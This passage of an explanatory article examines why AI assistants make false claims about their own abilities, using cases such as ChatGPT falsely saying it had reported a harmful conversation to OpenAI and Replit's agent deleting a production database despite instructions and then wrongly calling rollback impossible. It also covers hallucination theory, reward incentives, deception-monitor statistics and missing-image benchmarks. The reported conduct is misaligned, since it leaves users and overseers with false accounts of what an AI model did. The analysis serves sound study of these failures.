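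None of OpenAI's published descriptions of GPT-Live mentions a timer. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model handles subjects such as self-harm and illicit behavior, but no test of timekeeping or of the model's claims about its own abilities. The card states that the voice models lack broad access to tools of their own. They pass harder work to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists web search, memory, images and connected apps among the abilities of the current version, GPT-Live-1.1. A connected app could in principle supply a timer. The product also uses the time zone of the user's device to interpret words such as "today," but a time zone does not measure elapsed time.

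Husk tested the new model, GPT-Live-1, on counting letters the day it came out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that he asked how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen," and the model answered two instead of four. Another user found that it miscounted the r's in "strawberry." These errors reflect a limit in the model's abilities but are little evidence of how it handles timing, so it is still unknown whether the current voice mode would invent a time for Husk's run. People can still choose the older Advanced mode, probably the one in his first video, until OpenAI retires it on December 11, 2026.

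### Reports never sent and work never started

Husk knew that the time was wrong because he had only just started running, but Allan Brooks had no similar way to check what ChatGPT told him about itself. Over weeks of conversation in 2025, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, persuaded Brooks that he had made an important mathematical discovery. According to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, when Brooks finally realized that the discovery was worthless, he told ChatGPT that he needed to report the incident to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation internally.

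Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation. According to Fortune (2025), he found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their exchange to the company for reinforcing delusions and psychological distress. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not file such reports.

This is the same access limit as the missing timer, with higher stakes. Brooks was trying to reach a person about harm ChatGPT had done, and ChatGPT told him it had already taken care of this. Someone who believes that has less reason to contact the company directly. Brooks told reporters that the episode left him shaken and feeling betrayed, but the effect of the false reports can't be separated from that of the weeks before them. The transcript shows that ChatGPT repeatedly made false statements about its capabilities, but it doesn't establish that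 these were lies, as TechCrunch describes them.

In the case of Caswell's cookie timer, ChatGPT similarly promised to let her know when the ten minutes were up. A chat model computes nothing between turns, so a promise to come back later is false unless the product has a separate mechanism for keeping it.

Some products can now work in the background. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reports that the desktop version, released in July 2026, lets a user start several tasks by voice and keep talking while agents complete them. In late September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company introduced "dots," agents that run on their own cloud computers and continue between conversations. Dots went first to eligible subscribers on two of the more expensive plans, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland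 and the United Kingdom could not get them at launch. "I'll work on this and message you when it's done" can now be true for a subscriber in Chicago and false for one in London. To get this right, an assistant needs information about which product it is running in and what the user has switched on, because the rule that ChatGPT never works in the background no longer holds.

### Court cases and the current year

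In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had no way to look things up. According to the judge's opinion sanctioning the lawyers, one of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. When he asked about the others, it told him that they were real too and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

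ChatGPT made two kinds of error here. It failed at a knowledge limit when it invented the decisions, producing plausible citations where it had learned no real ones. Vouching for them was a failure at an access limit, because it could not search either database and so had no evidence for what it said they contained. Schwartz's question was sensible, but he put it to the same system whose answer he was trying to check, and that system had no new information.

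In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access to Google's Gemini 3, posted on X about a different problem. When he told the model that the year was 2025, its replies rejected the date. He gave it articles and images as proof, and it responded that he had faked them with AI and listed supposed signs of forgery in the genuine material. He then noticed that he had left the model's web search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and accepted it.

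Karpathy suspected that the version he had been given came with an outdated system prompt. Some suspicion of users' claims was reasonable, because users do try to mislead models. But the model asserted a wrong date and invented evidence for it, rather than just saying that it could not verify the date. Like ChatGPT after the Altman clip, it had received the correct information and explained it away. It accepted the same fact from a search, so in this case the source seems to have mattered more than the fact.

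### Limits that did not exist

False denials by assistants can also do harm, as a case from July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data, although he had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work.

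An account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported failures, quotes Lemkin's posts. Replit's agent had told him that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's post is more direct evidence.

The agent was under-claiming, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own description of the rollback feature as covering "any database changes." The same passage refers to the user's development environment, and Lemkin had lost production data, so the agent may have had some reason to doubt that a rollback would work, but it had no good reason to be certain that it wouldn't.

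Fortune reports that Lemkin considered whether the agent had made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. The available accounts don't show which explanation is correct. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode for the agent. Those changes make a deletion less likely and recovery easier, but they don't ensure that the agent will describe the recovery options correctly.

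Assistants also claim limits they don't have, sometimes harmlessly. In a 2024 video reported by Futurism, GPT-4o's voice mode falsely told a user that it needed to breathe, "just like anybody speaking." People say such things when asked to talk without a pause, so the reply may just imitate what a person would say. Some false claims of ability could have the same cause, since a person asked to time a run will normally agree and later report a number.

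### Asking an assistant to explain itself

After the deletion, Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale, and it did. In August 2025, Benj Edwards, a journalist at the technology site Ars Technica, argued that it is a mistake to question an assistant in this way. He used the Replit rollback as one of his examples.

Edwards explains that a model treats "Why did you do that?" as another prompt to continue, though the user seems to be addressing someone who acted and can remember why. Most of what the model learned about AI systems in training came from descriptions of earlier ones, and it generally can't observe its training or the software around it. He adds that the wording of the question influences the reply, so an alarmed user who asks whether everything is gone is more likely to get an alarming answer. This may have happened to Lemkin, though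 nobody has tested it by asking the same agent the same question calmly.

Edwards's point about surrounding software is stronger now because an assistant may consist of several models, each with limited information about the rest of the system. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes how GPT-Live's voice model and the reasoning model behind it share the context of a conversation but run separately. When a user asks the voice model what ChatGPT can do, much of the correct answer is about a different system.

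His argument also applies to confessions. If ChatGPT had given in and told Husk that it had no timer, this would have been true, but it would not have shown that the model had known all along. Even with a working timer, it might have said the same to a user who insisted that it had none.

Some of what a model says about itself is useful, and Edwards's argument goes too far if it denies this. Willison got his list of Claude's tools by asking Claude, which was reasonable because the tool descriptions were in the model's context. A model can report what is in its context, at least when the question directs it there. Edwards's argument is strongest for questions about causes, such as why an agent deleted a database, because the answer usually isn't in the model's context. Finding out whether a model can ever answer such questions by drawing on its own internal states requires experiments rather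 than conversations with users.

### How often it happens

These cases don't show how often assistants make false claims about themselves. Calculating a rate requires a count of all conversations, including the uneventful ones, and usually only developers have access to those conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a measurement of deception in two *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI had an automated monitor read these chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged as deceptive about 4.8% of responses from o3, the older model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

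OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor flags. If both figures also hold for ordinary traffic, the actual rate is

actual rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

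For o3 this gives 4.8% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 4.6%. The false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out.

The monitor's precision may not carry over, because it depends on how common deception is in the conversations being monitored. Suppose the monitor flags 84% of deceptive responses and, as an assumption for this example, 1% of honest ones, whichever model it reads. At those rates, the rarer deception is, the larger the share of flagged responses that are honest.

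| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual rate, if precision is 81% for both models | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Actual rate, if the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses | 4.6% | 1.3% |

Under the second assumption, only about 53% of the flags on GPT-5 Thinking would be correct, compared with 80% for o3, so the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking would be larger than the published figures show.

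The fall could also be misleading if GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning were simply harder for a monitor to interpret. OpenAI added a relevant test to the card in April 2026. Averaged across the test settings, monitors could infer more about GPT-5 Thinking's behavior from its reasoning than about o3's. That makes a real decline more likely. OpenAI had trained the newer model to admit when it could not complete a task, which is a plausible reason for the decline, but the two models differ in many other ways. (The company also ran laboratory tests with missing images and broken tools, in which the rates were much higher.)

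These percentages cover more than errors about limits. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The card's examples include o3 claiming actions it had not taken, saying it had finished tasks it hadn't, and making up past experiences. ChatGPT's claim to have timed a run or reported a conversation would fit this definition. So would a confident answer to a history question after reasoning full of doubt, even though the answer might make no claim about the model. OpenAI says some of the deception it counted was relatively minor. In one category, GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 because it decided not to cite sources when its system prompt required them, often because there were no relevant ones. The card's chart shows the categories separately, but none corresponds to errors about limits.

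The measurement also misses some errors about limits, because a model that reasons its way to a false belief about what it can do, and then states that belief, has not misrepresented its reasoning. The Replit agent's denial that a rollback was possible might be such a case. The monitor also requires a written chain of thought, and OpenAI notes that models without one may have similar problems that are much harder to study. GPT-4o, the model that misled Brooks, did not produce one.

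The figures are also more than a year old. According to its release notes, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's main chat to GPT-6 in October 2026, so the 2.1% is for a model that most people no longer get when they open the app.

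## Why training can produce confident answers about absent abilities

ChatGPT could not time Husk's run because it had no timer, but it gave him a time anyway. This may be partly because a model that lacks a fact gives the reply that suits most situations. Training may also reward a model more for giving an answer than for admitting that it doesn't have one.

### Replies that suit most situations

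Let X stand for everything in the model's input, and C for a relevant fact that the input leaves out, such as today's weather. The probability of an answer A is then

p(A | X) = Σ<sub>C</sub> p(C | X) × p(A | X, C)

This is the average of the answer's probability across the possible situations, weighted by how likely each situation is given the input.

Take the driver who asked about the car wash in the rain. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days when people ask this, and the right answer is "yes" on a dry day and "wait" on a wet one. The probability of "yes" is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, is

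−0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 − 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.72

A weather report would remove all 0.72 bits of uncertainty here (a fair coin toss has one bit). Without the report, a model that always answers "yes" is wrong 20% of the time. A model that picks its answer according to the probabilities is wrong 32% of the time, because it answers "wait" on a random 20% of days rather than on the wet ones.

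The formula averages the probabilities of answers such as "yes" and "wait", not the answers themselves, which aren't numbers and have no average. An average answer would sound hedged, but the model picks one of the possible answers and may state it as confidently as if it could see the weather. "That depends on whether it's raining, which I can't see" would be right every day, but the model will say this only if training has made such replies likely.

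C can also be a fact about the product the model runs in, such as whether it has a timer. Suppose that 99% of the people in the training text who agree to time something have a timer. A model that relies on this text will act as if it almost certainly has one too, with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. If the product has no timer, the model will be wrong every time, whereas in the weather example "yes" is right on dry days.

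### Why a model that learns from true text still makes errors

The best-known theory of these errors is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They define hallucinations as plausible false statements and first analyze *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their main result is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

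They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half come at random from E. The task is to say whether each statement is valid. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

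G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

Here G is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, and M is the share of test items it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training text gives them. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, if the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions.

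The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Errors make up half the test, so each one has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of being the next item. The model generates any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Rejecting a valid statement also counts as a mistake on the test. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects, taken together, as much probability as the training text does, and if valid statements are few, most of that probability falls on errors. The proof does not depend on word-by-word prediction, although Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* attributes the factor to mistakes that build up from word to word.

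For example, suppose a model has learned nothing about when someone was born and always names a date, giving each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

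For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The argument builds on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

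These results apply to *base models*, which have had only pretraining, and they do not make hallucination inevitable, as Live Science reports. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated in their sense, because it does not match the training text. OpenAI also rejects the claim of inevitability in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, arguing that models can abstain.

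### How far the theory reaches

The theory fits knowledge limits, such as not knowing who owned a village shop in 1987, well but fits access limits less well. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on something outside the prompt and the reply. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Whether an assistant has a timer is often such an outside fact, unless the prompt lists its tools.

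Even with the tools listed, the bound does not explain a false "yes" to "Do you have a timer?" The question has one valid answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| and the threshold are both 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the model rejects both answers and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then zero, which means that statistics alone do not force the model to answer this question wrongly.

The assumption that the training text is valid causes a further problem. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no separate notion of truth and counted anything the source documents could contain as a fact. "I timed it, and it took four minutes and ten seconds" would count as a fact because a person could truthfully write it, but it is false when an assistant without a clock repeats it. A model can therefore learn false claims about itself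 from truthful text. The newer theory separates valid statements from errors but still assumes that the training examples are valid as the model's own replies. Kalai and colleagues concede that this assumption about the training dialogues is unrealistic, and they expect more errors where it fails.

### Why ordinary grading favors a guess

Developers could teach a base model to abstain during further training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". An assistant with a 1% chance of correctly guessing how long an egg has been boiling has an expected score of 0.01 if it guesses and zero if it abstains.

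Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score below a fair answer with factual errors.

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. The revision compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

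| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told always to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

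Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% confident then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading it expects 0.6 points for answering and should answer.

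In the *Nature* version, the researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer would therefore adopt the remedy if they count errors, but not if they rank models by accuracy.

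But benchmark scores affect training only indirectly, through developers' choices. Experiments that changed the reward itself provide better evidence that rewards cause guessing.

### Training experiments that changed the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two scoring rules. One gave abstentions the same score as wrong answers, and training with it soon reduced abstention to nearly zero. The other scored abstentions between right and wrong answers, and the model kept abstaining on some questions. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, *KARL* (2026) also found that scoring answers only as right or wrong eliminated abstention.

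The training method samples several replies to a question and favors those that score above the group's average. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer and lower than a right one, so training never favors it.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that four models all refused unanswerable questions much less often after reinforcement learning. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that gave expressions of uncertainty the same full score as right answers. The model Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Random abstentions would have left that accuracy about the same, so the model must have had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the new reward led it to use that information.

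Of these experiments, the one in *GRACE* (2026) comes closest to testing an access limit. It tested systems that answer from supplied text, which sometimes lacks the necessary evidence. One system, ARENA, was trained with a reward that didn't account for missing evidence. It did well on answerable questions and made up answers to the others. *GRACE* attributes this to the reward, which is plausible, but comparing separately designed systems can't isolate one cause.

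Together, these experiments are strong evidence that rewards can cause models to guess about facts. None of them involved timers or absent photographs, and outsiders don't know what rewards shaped the model Husk used.

Evidence from released models is weaker. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open-weight models before and after further training following pretraining, and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models, but not in the three base models. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward caused the increase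 is "possibly, but not proven."

### Objections to the proposed grading

The Live Science article argues that people would abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence would make each answer more expensive. These worries are reasonable for factual questions but apply much less to access limits. A user who is told that a photo did not arrive can attach it again, which is more useful than receiving an invented description. The assistant doesn't need to generate and compare several answers to find out whether its input contains an image.

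Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, object that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a discrimination score of 0.71, which they consider typical. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They would rather have models give uncertain answers with suitable hedges. This is a strong objection to strict abstention on obscure facts. For a missing image, though, discrimination could be nearly perfect, since an input with an image differs from one without. Yona and colleagues estimate that abstaining loses less than 5% of right answers once discrimination reaches 0.95. A hedged answer such as "This may be a brown dog" would also be wrong when there is no image to describe.

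Models may also fail to apply a stated penalty. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the stated threshold t had almost no effect on abstention in 12 versions of smaller open models. With t at 0.75, a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold also had almost no effect in a separate test where the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

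*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that penalizing errors in the training reward, though the right incentive for a rational agent, can drive some kinds of training toward constant abstention. According to KARL, training favors abstaining when every sampled reply to a question is either wrong or an abstention. Once all the replies are abstentions, they score the same, and the model stops learning. TruthRL avoided this collapse with a penalty equal to the reward for a right answer, but KARL describes it happening under the same scoring, so a mild penalty does not always prevent it.

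None of this undermines the claim that ordinary grading rewards guessing. The objections concern the cure.

### Human authors, older models and raters

Three other features of training could lead a model to misdescribe itself.

People wrote most of the training text, and they can see and use clocks, so a model may claim these abilities by imitating them. GPT-4o's voice mode perhaps imitated people too when it claimed to need to breathe. Statements such as "I have no way of measuring time" are rare in the text because people seldom have reason to write them. This explanation is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes first-person claims about seeing, hearing and measuring time.

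As Edwards observed, models also learn about AI from descriptions of earlier systems, many of which could not view images or search the web. A newer model that draws on those descriptions may deny abilities it has. This explanation is also a conjecture, and developers' own training could produce the same denials. Human conversation in the training text pushes the other way, toward claiming abilities, so the wording of a question may matter. "Can you time me?" resembles a request to a friend, while "As an AI, do you have access to a timer?" resembles the start of an article about chatbots.

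The third possible cause is that raters prefer replies that sound helpful. A rater who reads "Timer started!" in a transcript can't check whether the timer ever goes off, and may prefer that reply to a refusal. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but not whether raters reward false claims about timers and photographs. Naboulsi built an automatic rater that judged citations only by surface features, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favor longer answers even when these contain errors. Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that further training makes models overconfident.

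### When the absence is visible

Suppose a user writes "What is in the photo I just sent?" but forgets to attach it. The model has no information about what the photo shows. But the input is all the model receives, and it contains no image, so the model has enough information to determine that it did not receive a photo. In the formula, X determines that part of C, so the uncertainty about it is zero bits.

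Missing information explains why a model's description of a photo it never received would be wrong, but not why the model would describe the photo at all. The model has evidence that the photo is absent and doesn't use it. The same is true when a model claims it can set a timer, although the prompt lists the product's tools and a timer isn't among them. It is also true when a model reports the weather without a forecast, since it can't see the rain but could detect that nobody has given it a forecast.

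In other cases, a model may be wrong because nobody gave it the information it needed. A conversation may not show whether a rollback covers a production database or whether a product can work in the background. Some products also hide tools until the model searches for them, so an empty tool list does not prove that no tools are available.

There are at least two plausible explanations, both untested, for why a model might ignore visible evidence that a picture is missing. First, if every training question about a picture includes the picture, a model that checks for it gets no more reward than one that doesn't. This differs from rewarding guesses, because such training never includes a case in which checking would help. Second, software for collecting web text often drops the pictures and keeps the captions and comments, so models are trained on many confident remarks about pictures that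 were not in their input.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Errors fall when someone supplies the fact, and are rare when the input already settles it | Frequent descriptions of absent images |
| Unused evidence of absence | The model correctly says that it has no image when asked directly, but describes one when asked what it shows | Equal failure on the direct question |
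| Reward for answering | Errors increase after right-or-wrong training and fall when abstaining earns credit | No change when only the reward changes |
| Text by human authors | Base models already make the errors, mostly about things people can do | Equally frequent false claims to abilities that people lack |
| Text about older models | The model denies recently added abilities, even with the tool in its prompt | Denials just as common for abilities that models have long had |

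Some results fit more than one row. A model that admits the absence when asked directly but otherwise describes the image may not connect the two questions, or it may have learned to write descriptions because they score better than objections. Comparing the same model before and after a change in reward would help distinguish these explanations, as would measuring whether its internal activity reflects the absence while it writes the description.

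Adding "no image is attached" would give the model no new information, because the input already shows that there is no image. If errors still fell, that would be evidence against missing information as their cause. But like "you have no clock," the line might reduce errors only by hinting that the model should be cautious.

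## Tests in which an image, a tool or a needed fact is missing

When a user forgets to attach a photo, the model's input shows that the photo is missing. Several teams have left out an image, a tool or a fact that a request depends on to test whether models use such evidence.

### Questions about images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from late 2025 with questions about images that were not supplied. The Stanford University team built a benchmark, Phantom-0, of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to license plates and circuit diagrams. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray." The researchers sent every question as text alone, with no system prompt and no hint that anything was missing. They added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could also make sense without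 an image, such as one about the phase of the moon.

One paper uses *mirage* to mean a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The models it tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With no image supplied, Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified it. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

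The text around the question made a large difference. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a system prompt that told the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data." Testers often use prompts like this to improve accuracy on image benchmarks. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, which seems to have influenced the models more than the absence of an image.

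Starting the prompt with "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models detected missing images more often in the consumer apps than through the API, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers added that line. Asadi and colleagues infer that the apps have some safeguard. It could be just a sentence in the system prompt, like Anthropic's later warning to Claude Opus 5 that a user may mention a file they forgot to upload.

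GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted every other reply as a mirage. This rule can overcount or undercount mirages. A general list of the signs of diabetic eye disease would count as a mirage even if it described no photograph, while an invented description containing the word "possibly" might not. But the replies the researchers publish as representative are plain fabrications, so general answers probably account for little of the 60%.

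### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without providing an image. They used five prompts, one each for a skin mole, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a pathology image and an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity. They ran each prompt 200 times, changing only the random seed, so all the variation in the answers to a prompt came from the model's random choice of tokens.

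The most common answers included "normal" and the category for replies with no diagnosis, but the diseases together clearly outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a skin cancer diagnosis.

All five prompts falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the test does not show how often Gemini 3 Pro would diagnose a missing scan without that statement. The test also covers only one model. In a published example from Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported no abnormality in a chest X-ray that did not exist. That error could also do harm by reassuring someone who is ill.

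Asadi and colleagues describe the pattern as a skew toward alarming interpretations under uncertainty. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that the answers reflect when people usually write such text. People tend to ask about a mole because it looks suspicious, and published medical images often illustrate a disease. If the scan is missing and the model answers with whatever usually follows such a request, it would often name a disease.

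### Right answers without images

A mirage can still lead to a correct answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the pictures, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

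These scores need a correction for chance, because a model that picks at random from four options is right 25% of the time. The researchers' published counts make this possible for three of the benchmarks. The last column below subtracts the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing, assuming four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the others.

| | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Score above chance |
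|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

A good deal of accuracy remains after the correction, but less than the headline figure suggests. The counts also contradict the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points to a base of 32.1 on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to a base of 37.9 on MedXpertQA-MM.

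The prompts for these three benchmarks told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer," so a model that noticed the missing image was not allowed to decline. The scores therefore measure how well the questions can be answered from their text alone, and are poor evidence of how often models fail to notice that an image is missing.

A model can score well on questions about images by using only the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers suspect that models trained on images and text together also learn to rely on the text. If the question alone often suggests the right answer, a model can get most of the available reward without using the image, so training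 does little to teach it to check whether an image is there. They did not test this by changing the training.

Models use images on at least some tasks. The researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on those from MMMU-Pro, so the images clearly helped. It scored only 15.4% on those from MicroVQA, which suggests it got little from the microscope images.

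### What changes when the model is told to guess

In the same study, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images. In one condition, they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, they used the system prompt to tell the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower in the second condition on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

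Neither condition included an image. If GPT-5.1 had already taken this into account in the first condition and was guessing without saying so, the notice added in the second would have given it no new information, and its accuracy should have stayed about the same. The drop in accuracy suggests that it had been answering as though an image were there.

Models gave more right answers when they acted as if there was an image than when they admitted there was none. If this also happens in training, rewarding right answers would encourage models to imagine the picture. Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess without it, but this check will miss questions that a model can answer only when it acts as if it can see the image.

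Asadi and colleagues conclude that models have at least two ways of operating, a cautious one for guessing and another that draws on hidden patterns in the questions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the added text also told GPT-5.1 to guess and to write out its reason, and either instruction could have lowered its accuracy. Adding only the sentence "The image is missing" would have been a cleaner test. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism without examining the model's internal activity.

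### OpenAI's training on impossible tasks

OpenAI had tried to train this behavior out of GPT-5 Thinking before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access or far too much work. Others required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. The rest lacked something essential, such as the image the user asked about.

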